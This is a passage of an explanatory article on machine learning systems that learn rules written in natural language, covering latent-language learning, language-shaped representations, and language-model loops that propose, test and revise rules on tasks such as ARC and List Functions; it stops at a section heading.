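# Natural language as a hypothesis space for machine learning

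## What it means to learn a hypothesis written in words

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of these programs store what they learn as numbers. A neural network that recognizes dogs, for example, has millions or billions of weights, which are adjustable numbers that together determine its output. Nobody can read a description of a dog from these weights. Fewer systems store what they learn as text. Such a system might take examples of input and output lists, produce a sentence like "reverse the list, then drop the first item", and then apply that sentence to new lists. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) did this with small networks trained for the purpose. Most later systems use large language models, the general-purpose text-predicting networks behind chatbots.

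### Four examples and three rules

The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines induction as inferring a general law from particular instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this definition too narrow to cover everything philosophers now study as induction, but the definition describes the machine-learning case well. Suppose a learner receives the first four rows below, with their outputs, and must produce an output for the fifth.

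| Input | Correct output | "Reverse the list" | "Swap the first and last numbers" | "Reverse lists of up to four numbers; leave longer ones alone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 | 9, 4 | 9, 4 | 9, 4 | 9, 4 |
| 2, 7, 5 | 5, 7, 2 | 5, 7, 2 | 5, 7, 2 | 5, 7, 2 |
| 8, 1, 6 | 6, 1, 8 | 6, 1, 8 | 6, 1, 8 | 6, 1, 8 |
| 3, 3, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 3, 3 | 5, 0, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 3, 3 |
| 6, 2, 9, 4, 1 | unknown | 1, 4, 9, 2, 6 | 1, 2, 9, 4, 6 | 6, 2, 9, 4, 1 |

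The fourth row rules out swapping, but nothing in the data rules out the contrived rule in the last column, which fits every example as well as plain reversal does and gives a different answer for the fifth list. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) treats this non-uniqueness as one of the main characteristics of inductive reasoning. In its illustration, the right rule is to swap the first and last numbers, but reversal also fits two of the four example pairs because they are so short. The same problem arises with examples made of words. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) pairs the input "The coffee is too hot" with the output "The, too, hot", which fits both "write all the words containing the letter T" and "write all the three-lettered words".

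A hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs and is meant to hold beyond the examples seen. For tasks with two possible labels, *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) defines a valid natural-language hypothesis as a string that can be used to label any example, including ones not yet collected. The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses a learner can represent and choose from.

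A learner cannot learn a rule outside that space, however many examples it sees. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) makes this point about formal description languages. If the language does not suit the problem, the concept may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn. In the paper's example, a learner has to work out when a certain method solves integrals of powers of cosine. The correct condition is that the power is an odd integer, but the learner's language has no term for "odd integer".

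When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, the learner also needs some other basis for choosing between them. This is its inductive bias, which Utgoff and Mitchell define broadly as anything that influences how the learner draws inferences from the examples. They add that a learner without any bias can do no better on new cases than random guessing. In the table, for example, whatever output we pick for the fifth list, some rule produces it and fits the first four rows, so those rows alone give no reason to prefer one output. A preference for short descriptions is one possible bias, and it favours "reverse the list" over the longer alternative.

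A hypothesis generalizes if it succeeds on inputs outside the training examples, and overfits if it matches those examples through details that do not hold elsewhere. A lookup table that lists the four correct outputs and returns an empty list for everything else would score perfectly on the examples and fail on the fifth row. The fifth row also shows a small distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later given. No training list had more than four numbers, and the two surviving rules give different outputs when the lists get longer.

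### From examples to a prediction

Every system that learns in words has three parts. The proposer is a model that generates candidate hypotheses from the examples. The hypothesis is a sentence or short text. The interpreter is a model or program that uses the hypothesis to make a prediction for an input. In the notation of Andreas and colleagues, the proposer is a distribution q(w | examples) over descriptions w, and the interpreter is a function f(x; w) that maps an input x to an output, given w.

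For the lists above, a proposer might return "sort from largest to smallest", "swap the first and last numbers" and "reverse the list". The system gives the interpreter each sentence with the four training inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. Sorting gives the correct output for one input, swapping for three and reversing for all four, so the system keeps "reverse the list". To process the new list 6, 2, 9, 4, 1, the interpreter uses only that sentence and the list, without the training pairs, and returns 1, 4, 9, 2, 6.

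The simplest way to choose a hypothesis is to count how many correct answers it gives. Some systems instead use Bayes' rule, which combines a hypothesis's prior (its weight before the data are seen) with its likelihood (how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true) to give its posterior (its weight afterwards).

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme in standard machine learning terms. A conventional network is a function f(x; θ) whose parameters θ are numbers, and training adjusts them to reduce the error. In the paper's version, f is a language model with frozen weights, and θ is its prompt, which must be written in words that humans can understand. The objective is the same, and only the set of allowed values for θ changes.

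The text alone does not determine the function, though, because different interpreters may apply the same rule differently, as Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*. For their list problems, they have a language model translate the sentence into a Python program and then run the program. Another system might give the sentence and the list directly to a language model and use the list it returns.

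### Readable and opaque hypotheses

A readable hypothesis is a sentence or short text that a person can understand. An opaque hypothesis is stored in weights, vectors or activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input), with no statement a person could read. Fine-tuning, which trains a model's weights further for a task, produces opaque hypotheses. Another technique also produces them but takes less compute. Engineers leave the weights unchanged and train a few vectors, which they place before the input, where the words of a prompt would normally go. These vectors act as an instruction but need not correspond to any words.

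In-context learning is the less obvious case, because the user sees only text. The user puts a few solved examples and a new input into a language model's prompt, and the model continues with an answer. The weights do not change, and neither the prompt nor the answer states a rule. The model may not even be using a rule that covers all inputs. *MIRAGE* (2024) reports that language models tend to rely on examples close to the new case, and can answer correctly without having induced the correct rule.

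One could ask the model to state its rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested how accurately such statements classify new items. The researchers built 48 artificial concepts over items with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, of which at most four mattered. They showed four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to rule out all but one concept. When the models labelled new items directly, they were right 67 to 83 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the models to state the concept and used that statement to label the same items, accuracy fell to between 50 and 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. The stated concepts mislabelled 32 to 39 percent of the items that the models had labelled correctly without them. The models typically named nearly every attribute as relevant.

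These were not the strongest models of 2026, and training narrows the gap. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on both tasks together, it recovered 97 percent of concepts of the type it had trained on and labelled 98 percent of items correctly. But the network still produced the label and the statement as separate outputs, and nothing made the label depend on the statement. The hypothesis it uses to label items is therefore still opaque, even when the statement is true.

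### Is the text the only route?

A readable hypothesis differs from other text around a machine-learning system because it is the only route by which the training examples affect the prediction. Qiu and colleagues enforce this condition by giving the interpreter no access to the examples, so the rule must contain enough information to handle new inputs.

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) formalizes the condition for a problem in education. One language model, the encoder, reads a student's past answers X and writes a summary S = f(X). A second, the decoder, estimates the probability g(q, S) that the student will answer a new question q correctly, using only the question and the summary. If the summary omits that the student struggles to multiply by six, the decoder can't take this into account.

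If a system makes its predictions first, and it or another model then explains them, the explanation fails the test because deleting it would not change any prediction. The concepts stated in Liu and colleagues' first experiment were explanations of this kind.

A chain of thought, the working that a language model writes out before it answers, can influence the answer. But it usually describes only one input, as in "the last number is 1, the one before it is 4", and doesn't commit the system to anything about the next list. If the training examples are in the same prompt, they can also affect the answer directly. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a text about one input can leave out the learned rule even when the predictor receives nothing else. A model describes an image in words, and a classifier assigns a label from the description alone. A reader can learn from the description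 what the system detected in that image, but what the system learned from the whole training set, which descriptions go with which labels, is stored in the classifier's weights.

An instruction from a person can match a learned hypothesis word for word. If a programmer types "reverse the list" into a prompt, the interpreter will treat it exactly as it treats the same sentence from the proposer. But the programmer already knew the task, whereas the proposer had to infer it from training examples. Automatic prompt tuning can produce something between the two. Xiao and colleagues observe that it often yields a generic instruction, which may be readable but does not describe the pattern in the data.

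Programs are the hypotheses most similar to sentences. A learned program can contain all the information that passes from the examples to the predictions, and a trained person can read it. Unlike a sentence, a program gets its meaning from the definition of its programming language, which determines what it does in every case but requires someone to supply the basic operations. Andreas and colleagues note that nobody can write by hand a program that recognizes a small dog, but a network can learn what "small dog" means from captioned images.

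Several current systems use both sentences and programs. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), each hypothesis pairs a sentence with a Python program. The system prefers short sentences but requires the program to match the evidence. *Hypothesis Search* (2023) generates several programs from each sentence, checks them against the training examples, and revises those that fail. The examples therefore influence the prediction a second time, through the code, and a vague or slightly wrong sentence can be paired with a program that works. This makes the program a better guide than the sentence to what such a system learned.

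Designers sometimes deliberately add a second route that lets information bypass the words. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first predicts human-understandable features of an image, such as whiskers and a tail, and then predicts the label from those. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that the chosen concepts limit how accurate the model can be, so one variant passes extra information, such as an unreadable vector, around the concept layer. Designers face the same temptation whenever words leave out something useful.

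### Two questions about readable hypotheses

There is good reason to hope that readable hypotheses generalize as well as opaque ones, because human languages have grown up around distinctions that people found worth making. Andreas and colleagues compare two visual concepts. "Left of the circle" is much easier to say than "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column", and far more likely to matter. A learner that searches through sentences starts with a bias toward such distinctions. When the truth can be worded compactly, a description can also capture nearly all of it. Berthon and van der Schaar specified the skills and misconceptions of simulated students, and the language model GPT-4o predicted the students' answers with 98 percent accuracy from a correct written description.

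Many useful patterns have no such wording. People recognize a friend's walk without being able to describe it, and a network with millions of weights can combine thousands of faint cues, too many to list in a sentence. In the 1990s, the statistician Vladimir Vapnik argued more generally that someone who needs answers for particular cases should not first solve the harder problem of finding a general rule. A learner that must put its rule into words takes on that harder problem, and then depends on an interpreter that may misapply the rule.

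Readability can sometimes help oversight, that is, people's ability to check, correct or reject what an AI system has learned or is about to do. In Honovich and colleagues' experiments, a language model given examples of plurals wrote the instruction "Add 's' to the end of each word". Anyone who reads this instruction can foresee the error on "child" and can repair the rule by typing a better one.

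For a task in which the correct output for "won" was "lost", the same experiments produced the instruction "Reverse the input". A reader would probably take this to mean spelling the word backwards, which turns "won" into "now", but an interpreter that takes "reverse" to mean "opposite" would answer "lost". With that interpreter, the instruction would generalize well but mislead the person checking it. A hypothesis is faithful when it affects predictions in the way a person reading it would expect. Whether this one is faithful depends on the interpreter, which in most of these systems is a large neural network as opaque as any other.

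## Latent language: the first learners that searched over descriptions

In 2017 there were no general-purpose language models that could follow almost any English instruction, so Andreas and colleagues had to train their own interpreter before they could search for rules to give it. They knew of no earlier work that had framed a general learning problem as a search over natural-language strings. They called their method learning with latent language, or L3. The language is "latent", or unobserved, because the system receives only examples of a new task and has to infer the description.

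L3 is designed for few-shot learning, in which a system has only about five or ten examples of a new task and can easily overfit. One existing remedy was program synthesis, the search for a short program that fits the examples, but it depends on hand-written basic operations. Another was multitask learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks and has a separate vector of numbers, θ, for each one. To learn a new task, the system fits a new θ and keeps the rest of the network fixed. L3 follows the multitask scheme but replaces θ with a sentence.

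### Two optimization problems

The first phase uses tasks that already have descriptions. Task i consists of inputs xᵢⱼ, correct outputs yᵢⱼ and a description wᵢ. The interpreter f has weights η, which all tasks share. Training looks for the weights that give the most accurate predictions when the interpreter receives each task's own description:

η* = arg min over η of Σᵢ Σⱼ L( f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ )

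L is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the correct output, and "arg min" means the value of η that makes the sum smallest.

In the second phase, the system meets a new task with a few examples and no description. It keeps the weights fixed and looks for a string w in S, the set of all possible strings:

w* = arg min over w in S of Σⱼ L( f(xⱼ; η*, w), yⱼ )

Both problems minimize the same kind of error, but the sentences are fixed and the weights vary in the first, while the weights are fixed and the sentences vary in the second.

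The second problem is much harder to solve directly. Networks normally learn by gradient descent, in which the training program works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Sentences can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Andreas and colleagues trained a proposer on the same described tasks, but in the opposite direction, to produce the description from the examples. Its weights λ maximize Σᵢ log q(wᵢ | examples of task i; λ).

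For a new task, the system draws sentences from the proposer (10 in the image experiment and 100 in the other two) and keeps the one with the lowest training loss. In one image task, the candidates included "there is a green square", "a gray square is above a square" and "a red cross is below a square". The system kept the last because its interpreter score showed the best match with the example images.

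### Images, strings and buried treasure

The image experiment used ShapeWorld, a program that generates pictures of coloured shapes. In each task, the networks saw four pictures that shared a spatial relation, such as a white shape to the left of a yellow semicircle, and had to judge whether a fifth picture showed the same relation, as it did half of the time. The networks trained on 9,000 described tasks and were tested on 1,000 tasks. A grammar program generated all the descriptions from a vocabulary of 30 words, so they covered a very small part of English.

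L3 answered 70 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 59 percent for the multitask learner and 64 percent for a meta-learning system, which learns across many tasks how to predict directly from a new task's examples. When the researchers gave L3's interpreter the true description, accuracy rose to 78 percent. Bad guesses about the description therefore lowered accuracy by 8 points, and the interpreter still got 22 percent of the answers wrong even with the true description.

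Language seemed to help most with unfamiliar concepts. Half of the validation tasks, a separate set used to check and tune the systems, involved a relation that had not appeared in training. On the tasks with new relations, the multitask learner scored 49 percent, no better than guessing, and L3 scored 72 percent.

In the second experiment, each task showed five words before and after an edit, and the system had to edit a sixth. One rule turned "warding" into "warying" and "pedaled" into "peyaled", so the correct output for "chided" was "chiyed". Andreas and colleagues generated the rules at random and asked crowdworkers to describe them. Only workers who had edited the sixth word correctly could write a description, such as "replace d before a vowel with y". The researchers also made more training descriptions by swapping letters in templates like "replace first b with e". They could do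 this easily because they knew the formal rule behind every task, which someone who had only the descriptions would not know.

L3 produced exactly the right string in 76 percent of test tasks, compared with 62 percent for meta-learning and 50 percent for multitask learning. Copying the input unchanged would have been right in 18 percent.

The third experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The agent walked around a small map, avoided water and ended each attempt by digging for treasure in one square. Within a task, the treasure always lay in the same position relative to some landmark, for example one square to the right of the triangle. The map changed between attempts, and nothing the agent observed indicated that landmarks mattered.

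The agent had no examples at the start, so the proposer generated descriptions from q(w) instead of q(w | examples). The system drew 100 descriptions, tried each about ten times and kept the one that earned the highest average reward. This explores more efficiently than choosing network weights at random, because an agent with random weights usually wanders about, while an agent following a random description like "reach the star cell" heads for a particular place.

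Andreas and colleagues report learning curves for 50 new tasks. L3's reward stayed low during the trial period, then jumped above the multitask learner's as soon as the system settled on a description. Fine-tuning the network's weights then raised it further, towards the maximum of 3 points. By the end, the agent's behaviour depended on what the weights had learned about the new task as well as on the description.

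### Where the string-editing gain came from

Because every string-editing task had a known formal rule, Andreas and colleagues could also train a version of L3 on regular expressions, a notation programmers use to describe text patterns. They compared this version with the natural-language one on the validation tasks, where the meta-learner scored 66 percent.

| Language of the descriptions | One proposed description | Best of 100 proposed descriptions | Description supplied by the researchers | Proposed descriptions, run by a perfect executor |
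|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 80% | 75% | none exists |
| Regular expressions | 60% | 76% | 88% | 90% |

With a single proposed sentence, L3 did no better than the meta-learner, which used no language, so forcing the decision through a sentence gave no advantage by itself. The extra 14 points came from proposing many sentences and testing each on the five examples. The multitask learner also searched, by fitting its vector θ to the five examples, but it scored only 54 percent. This suggests that sentences were a better space to search than vectors, at least for these rules and networks.

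English also did slightly better than regular expressions when the system had to find the description itself, by 80 percent to 76, even though the regular expressions in the training data were always correct and the crowdworkers' sentences were not. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the variety of people's wordings helped the networks learn which features of a string mattered. But when the researchers supplied the descriptions, the correct regular expressions beat the human sentences by 13 points.

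L3 also did better with its own sentences than with those crowdworkers had written for the same tasks. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the system generalized better than the annotators, one of whom wrote "I have no idea" as the rule. But the comparison favours the system, because L3 tested 100 sentences and kept the one that worked best with its interpreter, while the human sentence was used without any such check. A clear sentence that the interpreter interpreted wrongly would have counted against the annotator. In the image experiment, the supplied descriptions, which were always true, comfortably outperformed the inferred ones.

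In the last column, a program that runs regular expressions exactly replaces the learned interpreter, and accuracy rises from 76 to 90 percent. The exact program rejects every candidate description that fails on an example, then applies the chosen one without mistakes. Andreas and colleagues conclude that anyone who has such an executor should use it. No exact executor exists for English, but the learned interpreter's 80 percent is almost nine tenths of the exact program's score.

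### Right answers from wrong descriptions

The sentences that L3 inferred for images rarely matched the true ones, even though its predictions were often right. Some mismatches are harmless. Andreas's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Language* (2018), reproduces an example in which the true description was "a square is above a red cross" and the system inferred "a red cross is below a square".

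Other inferred descriptions were wrong. For "a circle is above a yellow circle", the system proposed "a cyan circle is to the left of a rectangle". It still correctly rejected the new image, because knowing that the concept involved a circle was enough for that image. When a question has only two possible answers, a description that gets one shape right and the relation wrong will often lead to the correct answer, so 70 percent accuracy is a poor measure of how many descriptions were true.

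String editing is a stricter test, since a partly wrong rule usually spoils the output. But here too, L3 could give the right answer after inferring a wrong description. In one task, the crowdworker's rule was to replace a final consonant with "nl", which turns "bedecks" into "bedecknl". L3 inferred "drop last two and add n l". Following that instruction would turn "initials" into "initianl", but the interpreter dropped only one letter and returned the correct "initialnl".

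The sentence was not faithful, and the search could not have detected this because the second optimization problem scores only the interpreter's outputs. In L3, training on human descriptions at least ties the words to their ordinary use. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) shows that the words can drift from that use when a later system trains both networks together for reward.

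### Did the sentence matter at all?

L3's training teaches the system to classify with sentences. It also changes how the network represents images, because the network must pick up the features that people mention in order to match pictures with descriptions. In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) suspected that the better representations explained the improvement and that the sentence was an unnecessary bottleneck.

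To separate the two effects, they built a system that uses language only during training, and called the approach language-shaped learning, or LSL. A network turns each image into a vector and averages the vectors of a class into a prototype. It then compares new images with the prototypes. During training, a second network has to generate the class's description from its prototype. The training objective adds the two errors together:

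total loss = classification loss + λ × description loss

Here λ sets how much weight the descriptions get. After training, Mu and colleagues discard the second network, so the system classifies new images without producing or reading any text.

They compared the systems on ShapeWorld and on photographs of birds. Each bird task gave the system one photograph of each of five species that were not in its training data, and the system had to sort new photographs into those species.

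| System | ShapeWorld | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning without language | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| L3 | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| LSL | 67.3% | 61.2% |

On ShapeWorld, L3 again beat the meta-learner by six points, although both scored 3 to 4 points lower than in the original experiments. The margins of error are about one point, so LSL and L3 are effectively tied on this dataset. On the birds, L3 did worse than a system that had never seen a description. LSL made predictions up to 50 times faster than L3 because it did not have to generate and test sentences.

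This result conflicts with a comparison in the original paper. Andreas and colleagues also tried a meta-learner that predicted descriptions during training and ignored them afterwards. It did no better than ordinary meta-learning on the image test (64 percent for both) and slightly worse on strings (59 percent against 62). Mu and colleagues attribute the failure to its use of separate networks for the example images and the new image. Only the first network learned to predict descriptions, so the second overfit.

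For images, then, L3's higher accuracy is not evidence that readable hypotheses generalize better than opaque ones, because LSL, an opaque learner trained on the same descriptions, did at least as well. LSL may not even have needed full sentences, since it lost surprisingly little accuracy when Mu and colleagues shuffled the words within each ShapeWorld description.

The objection is weaker for string editing, where a single inferred sentence gave no advantage over meta-learning and the whole improvement came from testing many candidates against the examples. LSL has no such step. Mu and colleagues did not run LSL on string editing or the treasure hunt, and they limit their conclusion to visual tasks like those they tried.

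The bird experiment was also a poor test of learning rules. Crowdworkers had described individual photographs without reference to the species, and Mu and colleagues pooled 20 of these captions for each species. Some captions therefore mentioned features of one bird that others of its species lacked. L3 had to learn to write such descriptions from very little text, and some of its descriptions contained obvious factual errors. L3's accuracy rose towards the meta-learner's when it had more captions per species.

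Evidence that language can shape representations also comes from outside image classification. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects in simulated rooms. Agents that also learned to predict explanations, such as which feature made an object unique, succeeded over 90 percent of the time. In the three-dimensional version, agents without explanations stayed near chance. The successful agents needed no language after training. The experiment shows that shaping works, but not that it works better than a language bottleneck, because Lampinen and colleagues did not test a system that decides through a sentence.

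How much accuracy a bottleneck loses depends heavily on the quality of the text. Nishida, Nishida and Nishioka (2022), in *Improving Few-Shot Image Classification Using Machine- and User-Generated Natural Language Descriptions*, returned to the bird photographs with a better text model. Their classifier reached 49.6 percent accuracy from generated captions alone, and 63.1 percent from images alone when captions were used only in training, as in LSL. It reached 67.5 percent with both the image and the generated caption, and 73.1 percent with the image and a human caption. The captions contained useful information, but the system benefited from it only when it could also use the image.

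Udo and Koshinaka (2024), in *Reading Is Believing*, closed that second route and used much larger captioning models to sort social-media photographs by type of disaster. A text classifier given only the captions scored 42.4 percent with a small, older captioner and 85.1 percent with the best recent one, slightly above the best image classifier's 84.2 percent. The highest-scoring captions came from a tool that writes prompts for image generators. They were hard to read, because the tool strings together dozens of phrases, some irrelevant, like "movie poster". The best captioner that wrote ordinary sentences reached 78.1 percent.

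Udo and Koshinaka also had more than 12,000 labelled training images, so their problem was not few-shot. In both of these later systems, as in caption bottleneck models, the text describes a single image, so neither tests whether a sentence is a good way to express the rule itself.

### The cost of annotation

L3 could learn a new task without a description only because people, or a grammar program, had already described hundreds or thousands of similar tasks. A new kind of problem needed a new set of descriptions. In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) trained an agent to plan household chores, such as cooking an egg, in a simulator, with descriptions for only 10 percent of the demonstrations. They started from a language model pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural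 Language*, Ellis (2023) removed the need to collect descriptions for each new family of tasks by using pretrained language models both to propose hypotheses and to translate them into runnable programs.

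## How language models propose, test and revise rules

L3 could choose among the sentences its proposer happened to generate, but it could not repair one. A pretrained language model can, because it can read a report of what a rule got wrong and write a new rule in response. Since 2023, most systems that search for rules with language models have run some version of this loop:

1. A language model reads the training examples and writes several candidate rules.
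2. The system turns each rule into a program, or gives it to a model that applies it directly.
3. It runs each rule on the training inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
4. If a rule gets everything right, the system keeps it. Otherwise it sends the errors back to the language model, which revises the rule or the program.
5. The surviving rule processes the new inputs.

Qiu and colleagues score each rule by the share of training examples it gets right. For a rule h, an interpreter I and k examples,

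s(h) = (1/k) × (number of examples for which I(h)(xⱼ) = yⱼ)

In each round, the model proposes N rules and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The loop ends when a rule scores 1, or after T rounds. If several rules score 1, the system picks one of them, though it could instead weight them all with Bayes' rule.

### A wrong rule and its correction

Suppose the correct rule is to keep only the first number of a list, an example Qiu and colleagues also use. In the first round, the model proposes "keep the last number", which fails on every list below, and "keep the smallest number", which fails on one.

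| Training input | Correct output | Round 1: "keep the smallest number" | Round 2: "keep the first number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6, 1, 8 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The system translates the better rule into the Python expression `min(x)` and runs it. For the input 6, 1, 8, the rule gives 1 instead of the correct output, 6, and the system reports this failure to the model. The model then proposes "keep the first number", which becomes `x[0]` and passes all three examples. For the new list 9, 4, 7, the system returns 9.

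The feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. The model could also have answered "keep the smallest number, unless the list contains a 1, in which case keep the first". That rule passes the same three examples and returns 4 for the new list. Qiu and colleagues saw GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, revise rules this way. In one task, it changed a rule to remove the value 2 into a rule to remove the value 6 if present and otherwise the value 2. Because the model tended to add exceptions instead of starting afresh, it rarely recovered when its first idea was entirely wrong, which is a good reason to sample several first ideas.

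### Sentences first, then code

In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues keep the sentence fixed and revise the programs that GPT-4 writes from it. If no program passes every training example, the system shows GPT-4 each program's error message or first wrong output and prompts it for a corrected version. If none passes them all after a set number of rounds, the system selects the program that passes the most.

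Wang and colleagues' hardest test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, up to 30 cells on a side, and the solver must produce the output grid for a new input. Turning an input into its output might involve mirroring a shape, counting objects or filling an enclosed area. They drew 100 of the 400 training puzzles at random and gave GPT-4 the grids as arrays of numbers.

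| Method | Puzzles solved without revision | Puzzles solved after up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the output grid directly | 17 | – |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs and no sentences | 23 | – |
| GPT-4 writes 64 sentences, condenses them to 8, and writes 8 programs for each | 24 | 30 |
| A person picks a correct sentence from the 64, and GPT-4 writes 8 programs | 26 | 33 |
| A person writes the sentence, and GPT-4 writes 8 programs | 38 | 45 |

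Wang and colleagues conclude that both the sentences and the code help. For ARC, the table supports the benefit of the code better than that of the sentences. The version without sentences solved 23 puzzles, but the paper describes no revision rounds for it, so its score is best compared with the 24 puzzles that the full system solved before revision. Most of the difference between 23 and 30 may therefore come from the feedback.

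The sentences help more clearly on two simpler datasets. On 1D-ARC, which replaces the grids with single rows of cells, the version with sentences solved 73 percent of tasks using 64 programs per task, and the version without them solved 61 percent using 80. On List Functions, a set of number-list tasks from cognitive science, the scores were 69 and 59 percent, both using 64 programs per task, and direct prediction scored 31 percent. On 89 string-editing tasks like those spreadsheet users face, both versions scored 94.3 percent, so GPT-4 could apparently write those programs without first putting the rule into words.

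In another comparison, GPT-4 wrote a rule in words and then produced the output grid itself, without using code. It solved 19 puzzles, two more than with no rule, and did no better when the researchers supplied rules that people had written. With the same human rules and a Python interpreter, the system solved 45.

Wang and colleagues condensed the 64 sentences to 8 only to save money. Testing a single sentence could cost up to $1.50 in 2023, so testing all 64 could have cost almost $100 per puzzle. Results from the version in which a person picks the sentence give an estimate of what testing all 64 would have achieved, because the researchers found only one puzzle where a program passed all the training examples but failed the test. By this estimate, condensing the sentences instead of testing them all meant solving about three fewer puzzles.

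It also made some of the sentences vague. One summary included an instruction to extract the coloured shapes and "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern", but specified no pattern. GPT-4 still wrote a correct program from it with the help of the training examples.

An older program with no language model solved 43 of the same 100 puzzles, only slightly fewer than the best of these results. It searches through combinations of grid operations that its programmer wrote by hand.

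### Revising the sentence itself

Chen and colleagues classify *Hypothesis Search* as selection and Qiu and colleagues' method as iteration. Both methods iterate, but Qiu and colleagues use errors to revise the rule itself.

GPT-4 was tested on four datasets. In ACRE (100 tasks), the model sees which groups of objects switch on a machine and must work out which objects are responsible. In MiniSCAN (100 tasks), it learns to translate made-up words into sequences of colours from 14 examples. List Functions (250 tasks) gives 8 examples per task, and MiniARC (130 tasks) gives 3 pairs of 5×5 grids. Only List Functions and MiniARC use rules in ordinary English, which the model translates into Python. For ACRE, the rule is a list that sorts the objects into categories, and for MiniSCAN, it is a formal grammar that a parser runs.

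The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the system answered every new example correctly.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| One rule, one round | 45.0 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.8 |
| Five rules, one round | 48.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 9.2 |
| One rule, up to three rounds | 47.0 | 95.0 | 52.8 | 6.9 |
| Five rules per round, up to three rounds | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |
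| The same, but GPT-4 applies the rules itself | 32.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 |

Proposing more rules per round and running more rounds usually helped. The exception was MiniSCAN, where three rounds with five rules each did worse than three rounds with one. Qiu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the loop selects the rule that best fits the training examples, and with more candidates, one is more likely to fit them by chance.

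Counting only fully correct tasks favours rules, because a system that applies one rule throughout tends to get a whole task right or wrong. Direct prediction handles each new example separately, and on MiniSCAN it answered 62 percent of examples correctly without completing any task. If we count individual examples, the advantage of rules on List Functions shrinks to 71 percent against 65, and on MiniARC direct prediction scores higher, with 33 percent against 19. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some MiniARC tasks depend on matching visual patterns, which direct prediction does better.

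The rules GPT-4 wrote for these grids were also hard to read. In one task, a yellow shape falls and any row it completes disappears. One crowdworker wrote "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it", and other workers drew on everyday ideas such as staircases or Tetris. GPT-4 instead wrote a list of conditions on single cells, for example that a 1 stays a 1 if its left and right neighbours are 0.

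### Stating a rule and applying it

The last row of the table shows what happens when GPT-4 replaces the program that runs the rules. Qiu and colleagues also tested this more directly by asking GPT-4 to apply its own rules, found by the full loop, to new inputs. On MiniSCAN, the share of tasks it completed fell from over 80 percent to almost zero. Two weaker models had the same difficulty with rules in English. On List Functions, GPT-3.5 fell from 35.6 to 24.0 percent and Anthropic's Claude 2 from 36.0 to 24.8. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to take a majority vote over several attempts, did not close the gap.

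Qiu and colleagues call language models "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" and "puzzling inductive reasoners", because the models can fail to apply rules they have proposed, whereas a person who has worked out a rule can normally use it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Performance fell most on a formal grammar whose rules call on one another repeatedly, and a person working through it without paper would also make mistakes. The loop had also selected rules that worked with the symbolic interpreter (the parser or Python), so it excluded any rule that GPT-4 would have applied correctly but that was garbled in translation to Python. The gap was moderate for rules in plain English. When GPT-4 itself tested and applied the rules throughout, it completed 52 percent of the list tasks, compared with 61 percent for the version with Python.

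It is less clear how much of the gap remains in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through many steps before they answer and so should make fewer slips when applying long rules. The rule-search systems that do best on ARC in 2026 still run their rules as code, so their scores don't measure how well the models would apply the same rules unaided. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, models showed the opposite weakness, labelling items more accurately than the rules they stated did.

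Even with an exact interpreter, a language model still has to translate English rules into programs. *Hypothesis Search* gives an example of how this can fail. A person's rule for one puzzle referred to a "color pattern on the left side", which GPT-4 took to mean the first three columns. GPT-4's own rule for the puzzle mentioned a "3x3 colored square", which it translated correctly.

### Where the search goes wrong

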